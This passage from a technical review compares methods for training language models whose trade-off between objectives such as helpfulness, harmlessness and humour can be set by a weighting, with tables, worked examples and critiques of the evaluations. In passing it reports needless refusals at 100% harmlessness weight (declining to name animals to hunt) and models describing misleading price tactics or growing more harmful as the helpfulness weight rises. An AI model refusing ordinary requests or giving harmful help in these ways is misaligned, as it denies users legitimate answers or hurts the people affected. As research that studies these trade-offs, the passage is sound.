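*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines the soup's structure with CLP's training. Its method, LambdaMix, gives each objective its own adapter on a frozen model. The same weighting sets how the adapters are mixed to generate answers and how the rewards are mixed to score them. Training compares several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. It starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range of weightings.

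They tested LambdaMix on four recent models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, and on maths problems with extra formatting instructions, it had a higher hypervolume than all the merging methods and other conditioned models they tried. A system that routes each request among specialist adapters did better on one of the four models, Olmo 3 7B.

The methods differed most in how far the knob moved their scores. On Qwen3.5-9B, turning the knob from one end to the other changed LambdaMix's helpfulness score by 1.93 points and its harmlessness score by 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for a model given the weighting in its prompt. LambdaMix's scores moved in the wrong direction once in the sweep, compared with five times for the prompted model.

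An ablation on the same model shows which part of the training matters:

| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Varying only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights during training was no better than varying neither. When the rewards stay equally weighted, training pushes every mixture toward the same behaviour. A fixed mixture gives the model no information about which reward weighting applies. The knob works only if training scores each mixture using its own reward weights. The three restricted versions had respectable hypervolumes despite their narrow ranges.

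Average scores also hide uneven behaviour on single prompts. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix refused to answer at 100% harmlessness, explained scarcity tactics with a warning at equal weights, and described misleading price comparisons at 100% helpfulness. The helpfulness score rose steadily from 4.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8.

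The gains were smaller when the task was rewriting comments to reveal less about their writers. For this task, a simple average of specialist adapters remained competitive at some weightings on Qwen3.5-9B. But LambdaMix needed only one training run and 32,000 sampled answers, compared with two runs and 64,000 answers for the specialists.

### Keeping a few trained policies

A developer can also avoid untrained weightings by offering a few models and giving each user the most suitable one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes PALM, a method that chooses these models so that every weighting has at least one model that is close to optimal for it.

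To save training, PALM lays out a grid of weightings and trains models only where necessary. Between any two weightings, the best achievable total never rises above the straight line joining the best totals at those two weightings. In the earlier example with three answers, suppose the developer has models for the two corners, which write A and C and each score 0.9 at their own corner. The best total at equal weights is then at most 0.9, but A and C score only 0.5 there. The possible gap of 0.4 is too large, so PALM trains a model at equal weights and gets B, which scores 0.6.

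At a helpfulness weight of 0.75, the line between 0.6 and 0.9 limits the best total to 0.75. Model A already scores 0.70 there, so a new model could improve on that by at most 0.05. If the developer tolerates gaps of up to 0.1, models A, B and C cover every weighting and training can stop. A final step removes redundant models.

Using PALM, Kim and colleagues kept three to six models per task. On one task with four objectives, the grid had 14,911 weightings, and PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept 5. On held-out weightings, the worst shortfall of PALM's models was generally smaller than that of the same number of models trained at evenly spaced or random weightings. The comparison somewhat favours PALM because it trained more models than it kept, while the other methods kept every model they trained.

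The guarantee applies to the total reward, relative to what the same training method could achieve at that weighting. The style may not change visibly with each small change in the weighting, and a user whose weighting falls between two presets gets one of them.

Kim and colleagues also used PALM to find out which MOD weightings are worth offering, since MOD can produce any weighting without further training. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the equal-weight blend gave nearly the same answer as the blend at (0, 1), apart from a few garbled tokens. PALM instead chose (0.70, 0.30) as its middle setting, which gave an answer clearly different from those at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

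## Weightings between the trained ones: Multi-Objective Control

Soups, MOD and CLP build the weighting into the model's parameters or output probabilities. *One Model for All* introduces Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which puts the weighting in the prompt and trains a single model to follow it. The paper then tests the model on weightings left out of training.

### A goal in two parts

Like most methods that put a weighting in the prompt, MOC trains the model to raise the weighted sum of its rewards. It also trains the rewards to resemble the weighting itself. Let p be the weighting and R the average rewards the model earns when given it. Training tries to raise both of these:

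Σ pᵢRᵢ and −max(0, E − 0.1)

Here E is the average of the squared differences (Rᵢ − pᵢ)². The second expression is a penalty that applies only when E exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. Suppose the user requests (0.8, 0.2). Rewards that match these targets exactly incur no penalty. Rewards of (0.3, 0.9) miss them by 0.5 and 0.7, so E is 0.37 and the penalty is 0.27. The penalty pushes the first reward up and the second down.

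Reward models use arbitrary scales, so MOC first rescales each reward. It subtracts the running average, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. An average answer therefore scores 1, and an answer two standard deviations below average scores 0. This makes the targets modest, since an exact match for (0.5, 0.5) is one standard deviation below average on both objectives. Only the weighted sum therefore pushes the model toward good answers.

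An update that raises the weighted sum can also increase the penalty. At each step, the program therefore searches for the mixture of the two updates with the smallest size. In theory, this mixture either improves both parts of the goal or is zero, which happens when no small change can improve both. Computing it exactly would require a separate pass through the network for each objective. He and colleagues approximate it from quantities that reinforcement learning already computes. This approximation let them train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

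### Fishing and gathering wood

The game of fishing and gathering wood shows how this goal differs from maximizing a weighted sum. Each attempt at either task succeeds with a fixed probability, according to the Farama Foundation, which publishes the game. He and colleagues set both probabilities to 50% and ran the game for 200 steps, so the total of fish and wood averages 100 however the player divides the time.

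Suppose wood has 60% of the weight. A player who gathers x pieces of wood catches 100 − x fish, so the weighted sum is

0.6x + 0.4(100 − x) = 40 + 0.2x

With 60% of the weight on wood, the weighted sum is highest when the agent collects 100 pieces of wood and never fishes. With 40% on wood, the best policy is to only fish. Unlike agents trained on weighted sums, MOC's agent came close to the requested proportions, which for a 60% weight on wood means about 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish. A single network did this for all nine weightings from 0.1 to 0.9.

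In a weighted sum, 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish are worth only 52, compared with 60 for wood alone. The weights set an exchange rate of 1.5 fish per piece of wood, and a player with those values should gather only wood. MOC also treats the weights as shares of the outcome. Many users probably expect this from a dial, but a share only makes sense if the units are comparable and zero is meaningful. Humour scores have no natural zero, so the meaning of "60% humour" depends on the rescaling formula.

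### Order and quality at the trained weightings

For the main language experiments, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF prompts. They trained it on two trade-offs, humour against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness, using eleven weightings in steps of 0.1. They compared it with RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt, with Rewarded Soups, and with models trained separately on each of five weighted sums.

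| Method | Tau, humour–helpful | Tau, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.176 | 10.220 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.692 | 9.257 |
| Separate models | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.769 | 9.047 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.100 | 8.905 |

Each reversed pair of settings lowers Kendall's tau by 2/55, so RiC's 0.78 means it reversed six of the 55 pairs. The separate models also have a perfect tau, so tau does not distinguish MOC from them. MOC's clearest advantage is in hypervolume on humour and helpfulness, where it scores more than twice as high as any other method. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it leads RiC by about 10%.

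With two objectives, He and colleagues apply tau to the balance between the rewards. They draw a line from a fixed point, (−2, −2), to each pair of rewards and rank the pairs by the line's angle. The angle can move in the right direction even when both rewards get worse, as when they fall from (1, 1) to (0, −1) while the weight on the first objective rises. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a separate correlation for each objective, which would reveal the fall in the first reward. They recommend Kendall's tau when a reward only has to rise with its weight, and Spearman's correlation, which accounts for how far apart the ranks are, when the rise should also be roughly proportional.

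The scores come from reward models, and the sample answers are less impressive. When asked how to approach a crocodile, the model suggested distracting it with food when weighted 100% helpful, and wearing a really big hat when weighted 100% humorous. With an even split, it gave a garbled reply about enchantments and leather armour. When asked which superpower it wouldn't want, the model answered the question when weighted 100% harmless, but when weighted 100% helpful it listed some common powers and said goodbye. Training included all these weightings, so the faults are not failures to generalize.

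He and colleagues also removed each part of the goal in turn, using the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training goal | Hypervolume | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 10.905 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.334 | 0.56 |
| Match to the weighting only | 1.869 | 0.02 |

The last row is surprising because matching the weighting is the part meant to provide control. The tolerance may explain the result. A model that always scored (0.5, 0.5) would receive no penalty at seven of the eleven weightings, from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2), so the penalty does little to make the model distinguish between nearby weightings.

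The tau of 0.56 means that the model trained only on the weighted sum reversed 12 of the 55 pairs. An ideal model would reverse none, because lowering an objective's weight never moves the best answer toward that objective. The reversals are therefore a sign of imperfect training, not evidence that a weighted sum can't produce the right order.

### Four random sets of untrained weightings

To test generalization, He and colleagues drew four sets of random whole numbers from 1 to 100 and divided each number by 100 to get a weight for the first objective. They gave these weightings to MOC and RiC without further training.

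| Measure | MOC | RiC |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, humour–helpful | 1.0 on all four sets | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Tau, harmless–helpful | 1.0 on all four sets | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Hypervolume, humour–helpful | 17.0 to 19.7 | 16.3 to 16.7 |
| Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | 13.3 to 15.6 | 9.3 to 10.4 |

The tau scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each set had five weightings and so ten pairs. If so, MOC ordered all 80 pairs correctly and RiC reversed six. RiC learns from scores, so its training favors no weighting over another, and on average it ordered these weightings about as well as the original eleven.

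The hypervolumes are harder to interpret. He et al. conclude that quality did not degrade, but MOC's hypervolumes are mostly higher at the untrained weightings than at the trained ones. They warn against comparing the two tests because the random sets of weightings leave out parts of the front. But missing parts would lower the hypervolume, so something else must also differ, perhaps the reference point. At the untrained weightings, MOC's lead over RiC shrank from 112% to about 11% on humour and helpfulness, but grew from 10% to about 49% on harmlessness and helpfulness.

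He and colleagues also print five sample answers from this test. With 97% of the weight on helpfulness, MOC named fruits for someone with low potassium, while RiC recommended seeing a doctor. Each answer is to a different prompt, so the samples can't show whether changing the weighting changes the answer. One of the five weightings, (0.60, 0.40), was also used in training.

With two objectives, every possible weighting is within 0.05 of a trained one. A model that rounded each request to the nearest trained weighting would keep the right order unless two requests rounded to the same value. About two-thirds of random sets of five requests contain such a pair, so MOC's perfect scores make pure rounding unlikely. Smooth blending between neighbouring settings would be enough to explain the scores. He and colleagues describe the test as interpolation, which fits poorly with their suggestion that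 MOC handles preferences that "significantly differ" from those in training.

A stronger test would compare MOC at each untrained weighting with a model trained directly on it. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* for MODPO, an extension of DPO that trains a separate model for each weighting. They trained one group of models with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a second group with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They compared each model in the second group with the nearest model from the first, and with an average of the parameters of the two first-group models on either side of it.

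Neither shortcut consistently matched the directly trained model, although the neighbouring weightings were only 0.1 away. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A conditioned model might also interpolate better than separate models do, because all its settings share the same parameters. Even so, training on a nearby weighting does not guarantee behaviour as good as direct training.

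### How coverage thins with more objectives

Eleven weightings cover the range well only because there are two objectives. NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives the number of weightings on an evenly spaced grid. With q objectives and steps of 1/m, it is

(q + m − 1)! / (m! (q − 1)!)

For steps of 0.1, m is 10. The last column of the table counts the weightings that give every objective at least some weight.

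| Objectives | Weightings on the grid | Weightings that include every objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

Even training on the full grid would include only one weighting that combines all ten objectives, with each at 10%. NIST advises adding points in the interior, where every component is present, when predictions there matter.

The grid also fits requests less closely when there are more objectives. With two objectives, the nearest grid weighting is off by at most 0.05 on each weight, or 0.1 in total. If a user of a ten-objective model wants weights of 0.15 on five objectives and 0.05 on the other five, the nearest grid weighting is off by 0.05 on all ten, or 0.5 in total.

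The spacing of the training weightings matters as well as their number. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of placing 48 weightings among three objectives: at random, on an even grid, and with their own method, PALM. They counted a weighting as covered if some chosen weighting was within 40% of it, plus a small fixed margin, on every objective. Only PALM left no gaps. The even grid put too many points in the middle and too few near the edges, where a change from 1% to 3% triples an objective's influence. Lee and colleagues add that fixing the training weightings in advance can leave the hardest regions under-trained.

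### Three and six objectives

He et al. also tested MOC on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, at eleven weightings. Three put all the weight on one objective, three split it evenly between two, one weighted all three equally, and four used other mixes. They compared each reward with its own weight, which is a stricter test of order than the angle.

| Objective | MOC tau | RiC tau |
|---|---|---|
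| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Humour | 0.65 | 0.43 |

MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, compared with 27.6 for RiC. Its average tau of 0.66 is well below the perfect scores with two objectives, but even an ideal model might not reach 1, because when a user moves weight from humour to both helpfulness and harmlessness, the best answer may become much more harmless and slightly less helpful. Still, the tau for helpfulness was 0.51, which means that only about three-quarters of its comparisons were in the right order. The results do not separate trained weightings from untrained ones, so they give little evidence of how much of the disorder comes from thinner coverage.

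The six-objective test used a game called Fruit Tree, in which an agent moves down a branching tree to collect six nutrients. The experiment sampled 2,400 weightings, compared with the 3,003 in a full grid with steps of 0.1. MOC's average hypervolume was 15,606, compared with 5,742 for an agent trained on weighted sums. He and colleagues report no measure of order for this game, so the result does not show whether the agent followed its weighting.

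## Which weightings to train on: MO-ODPO and MAESTRO

He and colleagues trained MOC on eleven weightings fixed in advance. Most other conditioned models are trained with a random weighting at each step, so the developer has to decide how often to sample each part of the range. A poor choice can produce a model that gives only one or two kinds of answer, whatever the knob's setting.

### Drawing weightings from a Dirichlet distribution

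The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Its symmetric form has a single parameter, α. With two objectives, the probability density of giving the first a weight of w is proportional to

w^(α−1) · (1 − w)^(α−1)

When α is 1, this expression equals 1 everywhere, so all weightings are equally likely. When α is below 1, the density rises toward w = 0 and w = 1, so weightings near those extremes are drawn more often. When α is above 1, the density peaks at equal weights.

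| α | Draws with over 90% on one objective | Draws with both between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

With α = 5, only about one draw in 560 puts more than 90% of the weight on one objective. The distribution covers the whole range, but it produces extreme weightings so rarely that they are nearly out of range.

As the number of objectives grows, uniform sampling (α = 1) also gives the model less training on weightings dominated by one objective. With M objectives, the chance that any of them gets more than half the weight is M/2^(M−1), which is 75% for three objectives and 2% for ten.

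In its general form, the distribution has a separate parameter for each objective. The average weight on an objective is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, so parameters of 8 and 2 give an average weighting of (0.8, 0.2). Draws tend to fall closer to that average when the sum is larger.

### How MO-ODPO trains

MO-ODPO, the method that Gupta and colleagues compared with soups and RiC, draws its weightings from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. Each training step works as follows:

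1. Draw a weighting and round each weight to one decimal place.
2. Write it before the prompt in a form such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", marked as a system instruction.
3. Have the current model write two answers.
4. Score both answers on every objective, then add up each answer's scores using the weights. The reward models see only the original prompt.
5. Update the model to favour the answer with the higher total.

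The last step uses the DPO loss. If y⁺ is the winning answer, y⁻ the losing one, π the current model and π₀ the starting model, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, compared with the starting model.

Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, XS and XXS, on the helpfulness–harmlessness and summarization tasks. In every case, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, RiC and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same weighting in its prompt. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 answers from the XS models, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than its competitors'. Its lead was smallest over the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that training on many weightings accounts for much of the benefit.

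Rounding to one decimal place leaves only eleven possible weightings for two objectives, and the evaluation used the same eleven. The fronts therefore show how well the model learned the weightings it was trained on and don't test any others. They can still show the effect of training on some weightings only rarely, since α determines how often each comes up.

### Collapse to two kinds of answer, or to one

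Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with different values of α. On the helpfulness–harmlessness task, low values produced a model that could give helpful answers or harmless ones but could not balance the two. Higher values gave better control. On the summarization task, high values made the summaries bunch around a single point on the front. The best values were 1.0 for helpfulness–harmlessness and 0.7 for summarization.

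In the CLP experiments, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tried α values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on Reddit summaries. Lower values gave users more control over the results but may have made the Pareto front slightly worse. This agrees with the summarization result for MO-ODPO. The CLP paper nevertheless recommends α = 1 as a default and warns that large values can more easily cause mode collapse. Lee and colleagues interpret the CLP results as showing that models with the weighting in the prompt are particularly sensitive to the choice of α.

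Some apparent collapses may occur because training stopped too early. On news summaries, full CLP responded clearly to its weighting after 10,000 steps, whereas the prompted model needed 60,000. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues had already tried to strengthen the weights' effect by writing each one five times in the prompt, which helped, but further repetitions did not always help more.

The earlier example with three answers shows how sampling could lead to either kind of collapse. Answer A scores (0.9, 0.1), B scores (0.6, 0.6) and C scores (0.1, 0.9). The table gives the average weighted reward during training for an ideal model, one that never writes the compromise B, and one that ignores the weighting and always writes B.

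| Model | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer at every weighting | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.628 |
| Only A and C | 0.755 | 0.700 | 0.598 |
| Always B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With α = 0.5, the model that writes only A and C earns 99% of the ideal reward, so learning to write the compromise would add very little. With α = 5, the model that always writes B earns 96% of the ideal reward, slightly more than the one that switches between A and C, so reading the weighting adds little reward.

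The strength of the conflict between the rewards may partly explain why the two tasks collapsed in opposite ways. Lee and colleagues measured the rank correlation between pairs of rewards on a starting model's answers. It was about −0.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness, between −0.35 and −0.43 for humour and helpfulness, and −0.19 for summary quality and faithfulness. Centre-heavy sampling worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness in both MO-ODPO and MAESTRO, but it narrowed the range for humour and helpfulness in MAESTRO and for summaries in MO-ODPO. When two rewards conflict strongly, even a modest change in the weights probably changes which answer is best, so the model still benefits from using them. Three pairs of objectives are too few to establish this as a rule.

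### When a collapse is the correct behaviour

A two-way split is optimal when every compromise is too weak to win at any weighting, like the weaker B in the earlier example. But in the CLP paper's toy problem, the compromise, with rewards (0.75, 0.75), beats both extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whenever the first weight is between 0.25 and 0.75. A model that never gives the compromise loses up to 0.25 in reward.

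Researchers can't list every possible answer to a real prompt, so they have to compare models instead. In the MO-ODPO experiments, a higher α produced intermediate trade-offs with the same starting model and rewards, and Gupta and colleagues report that avoiding the collapse did not reduce quality on the front. Better-balanced behaviour was therefore possible, so the two-way split was a failure of training. Part of the intermediate range could still come from averaging over prompts.

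Giving nearly the same answer at every weighting can also be correct. Lee and colleagues trained a summarizer with a different reward model for summary quality and the same faithfulness reward, and its summaries were nearly identical at every weighting. Models trained separately for each weighting also spread out only slightly, so there was little trade-off for a knob to control. The correlation between these rewards was −0.185, almost the same as for the original pair, where the knob did have an effect. Correlation alone therefore doesn't predict how wide a front will be.

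Lee and colleagues re-implemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, and its fronts stayed collapsed through four passes over the data. They had searched over three learning rates, three values of α and two of β. They explain that DPO uses only the order of the two answers. Suppose one answer scores (0.6, 0.5) and the other (0.5, 0.4). The first scores higher at every weighting, so the model learns nothing about the knob from this pair. The range can widen only if the starting model already writes answers that gain on one objective and lose on the other. Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer, whereas the re-implementation trained only small adapters. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to their own setup and not to the method.

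### MAESTRO: changing the sampling during training

Because the best α varies between tasks, a developer who fixes it in advance may need several training runs to find a good value. MAESTRO starts from uniform sampling and adjusts the distribution as the model learns. Its goal is

max over θ, min over α, of the average of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where θ stands for the language model's parameters and α for the list of Dirichlet parameters. Training changes θ to raise the average reward. A second update, called the adversary, changes α to lower it by drawing more of the weightings at which the model currently earns least.

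The argument for this is that a model can have a high average reward and still do poorly at some weightings. Suppose an update raises the reward by 0.1 at 90% of the weightings drawn in training and lowers it by 0.1 at the other 10%. The average rises by 0.08, so ordinary training favors the update even though it makes the worst-served users worse off.

Each iteration of MAESTRO has five steps:

1. Draw eight prompts and a weighting for each, and have the model answer them.
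2. Compare each answer's reward on every objective with the rewards of the other seven answers. This gives a score between 0 and 1, a smoothed version of the answer's rank in the batch.
3. Combine each answer's scores using its own weighting. Call the result R and the batch average b.
4. Update the Dirichlet parameters.
5. Draw 64 new prompts with weightings from the updated distribution, and train the model on the ordinary weighted rewards by reinforcement learning.

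The update in step 4 multiplies each parameter αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where η is a step size, usually 0.1, and

gᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ)

The second factor is positive when objective i has an unusually large weight. If answers with large weights on that objective score below average, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises, so later draws give the objective more weight.

Suppose a simplified batch has two answers and both parameters are 1. The answer at (0.8, 0.2) gets R = 0.4 and the answer at (0.2, 0.8) gets R = 0.6. Then g₁ is about −0.07 and g₂ is about +0.07. The parameters become 1.007 and 0.993, and the average weight on the first objective rises from 50% to 50.35%. This is a small change, but training on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, allows about 470 updates in one pass through its 30,000 training prompts.

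If balanced weightings score worst, both parameters tend to rise and the sampled weightings move toward the centre. Lee and colleagues keep each parameter between 0.001 and 100 so that sampling never settles on a single weighting. Even with both at 100, the weight on each objective has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Training on only the worst weighting would ignore progress on all the others, and the target would jump whenever a different weighting became the worst.

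### Fronts, worst-served weightings and cost

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B and eleven weightings in steps of 0.1. The table shows the results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails. Scores are averages over five training runs, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest weighted rewards across the weightings.

| Method | Hypervolume | Reward at worst weighting | Gap | GPU hours |
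|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 2.00 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 2.03 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 2.16 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO also led on humour against helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 to Bone Soups' 6.98 and a worst-case reward of 1.08 to 0.67. A small gap is not enough by itself, because a model whose output doesn't change with the weighting can also have one. Panacea's gap is almost as small as MAESTRO's, but its worst-case reward is less than half as high.

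Training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours, and Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's fronts matched or exceeded those models' results. Each separate run took about 9.3 GPU hours, about as long as MAESTRO's single run. MAESTRO therefore saves time by replacing eleven runs with one, and its adversary adds little training time.

MAESTRO's advantage disappeared on summarization, where the rewards barely conflict. Its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, and Bone Soups had the better worst-case reward. Lee and colleagues expected the adversary to contribute little here, because the worst case hardly depends on the weighting.

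An ablation on HH-RLHF compared the adversary with three fixed values of α. For harmlessness against helpfulness, α = 5 was the best fixed value, and MAESTRO covered the same range with a better trade-off at every point. For humour against helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst, and MAESTRO reached regions that none of the fixed distributions covered. All three fixed distributions were symmetric, whereas MAESTRO can favour one objective, so an asymmetric fixed distribution might have performed closer to MAESTRO. MAESTRO also needs some tuning. Lee and colleagues raised the adversary's step size from 0.1 to 0.3 for three objectives.

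They identify the penalty for drifting from the starting model as another possible handicap for conditioned models. A specialist gives its one objective full weight, while a model shared between two objectives gives each half the weight on average. The same penalty is therefore relatively twice as strong in the shared model for any behaviour that doesn't vary with the setting. Dividing the penalty coefficient by the number of objectives improved the fronts, but those runs also let the model drift further before the training program tightened the penalty, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

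### Is a low-scoring weighting under-trained, or just hard?

Reward can be low under a weighting because the model has trained on it too little or because no answer scores well under it. More training helps only in the first case, and MAESTRO's adversary cannot distinguish between the two.

In the three-answer example, the best possible reward is 0.9 at each corner and 0.6 at equal weights, so even a perfect model scores lowest in the middle. Suppose a model earns the full 0.6 at equal weights but only 0.7 at the corners. The adversary will draw balanced weightings more often, even though the model can't improve at equal weights and could still gain 0.2 at the corners. A better target would be the shortfall, which is the best possible reward at a weighting minus the reward the model earns there.

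Lee and colleagues observed that MAESTRO's reward was much higher at the corners than near the centre, and concluded that the adversary concentrates on "genuinely conflicting interior trade-offs". But a fully trained model would show the same pattern, so we can't tell from this whether the centre was under-trained.

The objection still holds after step 2 replaces raw rewards with rankings inside the batch. Suppose a perfect model writes A at the weighting (1, 0), B at (0.5, 0.5) and C at (0, 1). A and C each score 1 because they rank first on the only objective that counts at their weighting. B scores 0.5 because it ranks in the middle on both objectives. With MAESTRO's smoothed ranks, the scores are 0.63 for A and C and 0.52 for B. The balanced weighting still looks worst, although the model is already perfect there.

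Ranking also keeps an objective with large numerical scores from dominating the adversary's updates. Lee and colleagues call the method a heuristic. They found that rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts.

The ablation is a better defence. MAESTRO did better than the fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, so its choice of weightings evidently helped, whatever made them score badly. But if the centre always scores lowest, the adversary should end up sampling mostly near the centre, and the fixed distribution that did so (α = 5) gave the worst results for humour and helpfulness. Perhaps the gradual shift matters, because the model learns the extremes before it concentrates on compromises. Researchers could run a more direct test with the models trained separately for each weighting, which give an estimate of the best possible reward at eleven weightings. They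 could compare MAESTRO with a version that samples weightings according to how far the model falls short of those estimates.

### What happens at the corners

At a weighting of (1, 0), the reward ignores the second objective. If two answers are equally harmless, a model set to 100% harmless gets the same reward for either, even if one is useless. Lee and colleagues note that the best policy at such a weighting may therefore leave room to improve the second objective without worsening the first. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model guards against this, by keeping the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers the same as in that model.

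At 100% harmless, MAESTRO refused to name animals to hunt. This may be an example, since the more useful reply it gave at equal weights was hardly dangerous. If the refusal scored 0.05 higher for harmlessness and 0.60 lower for helpfulness, it would have the higher weighted total only when helpfulness had less than 0.05/0.65, or about 8%, of the weight. With such scores, a user who wants a safe but useful answer would do better to ask for 90% harmless than 100%.

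A little weight on helpfulness wouldn't fix every needless refusal, because the reward model that favoured refusing the yogurt question affected the whole harmlessness-heavy half of the HH-RLHF fronts.

A draw from a Dirichlet distribution almost never equals a corner such as (1, 0) exactly, so without rounding the model has to generalize to the corners from nearby weightings. MO-ODPO rounds its draws, so the model trains on the corners directly. With α = 1, each corner receives about 5% of the draws.

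The wording of the prompt also affects the extremes. MAESTRO's prompt lists the percentages and then describes each objective. It tells the model to "avoid harmful, unsafe, or unethical content" for harmlessness, and to give brief, casual replies with quick questions or playful asides for humour. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions but kept the percentages, the model covered less of the range at the extremes, especially for humour against helpfulness. They suggest this is because these two objectives conflict more, but their own correlations show a stronger conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. A more likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model writes, and without the description, the word "humour" may not prompt the short, casual replies that the humour classifier scores highly.

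### A separate model for every reward coefficient

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) avoided the sampling problem by training a separate model at each setting. They converted Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. Their reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria. They fitted the initial weights to rankings that a language model made after reading the constitution.

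To study the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, they used requests for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe. Each request had up to four candidate answers: the two existing ones, a toned-down version of the harmful one, and a refusal. The program added a helpfulness bonus to the reward, with a coefficient of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or infinity, and picked the candidate with the highest total. The researchers then fine-tuned new copies of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B on the winning answers.

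As the coefficient rose, all three models became more helpful and more harmful. The same happened with types of harm that Gaebler and colleagues had left out of training, including psychological harm and discrimination. Helpfulness and harm rose together partly because the researchers selected requests on which being helpful conflicts with being harmless. The experiment shows that the coefficient can move a model along this trade-off, but not how often the trade-off arises in ordinary use.

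The infinite coefficient has an advantage over a corner weighting because it still uses the other objectives to break ties in helpfulness, while a corner weighting gives them zero weight. The program first finds the candidates with the highest helpfulness score, then uses the rest of the reward to choose among them. If two answers are equally helpful, the less harmful one can still win.

With a fixed list of candidates, an infinite coefficient has the same effect as a sufficiently large finite one. Suppose the most helpful answer leads the runner-up by one point on helpfulness and trails it by three points on everything else combined. It wins at any helpfulness coefficient above 3.

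Each model was trained at its own coefficient, so the results don't measure generalization between settings, but they do provide the kind of reference a conditioned model should be compared against. The number of models to train grows quickly, however. Gaebler and colleagues also varied a coefficient for political lean, with seven values from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Combining these with the five helpfulness values, and leaving out the two cases in which both coefficients are infinite, gives 33 models for each starting model.

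The grid also showed how much each knob affected what the other controls. Changing the political coefficient had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness coefficient generally kept the models in the same political order but made some of the most conservative ones more liberal, particularly versions of Gemma.

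## New objectives and new graders: what the model has learned

Most of the tests described so far changed the weight on each objective but kept the same objectives and reward models. Changing an objective or a reward model gives better evidence of what a conditioned model has learned. A model that answers more cautiously when a user raises the harmlessness setting may be acting on the meaning of "harmless", or it may have memorized which kind of answer goes with which setting. Its training scores would look the same either way.

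### From untrained settings to learned rules

Several rules can fit a model's behaviour at the trained settings, and some of these rules imply different behaviour at untrained settings. Testing the model at those untrained settings can therefore show which rules fail to describe it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. A model trained in such an environment may follow the unintended objective in new situations.

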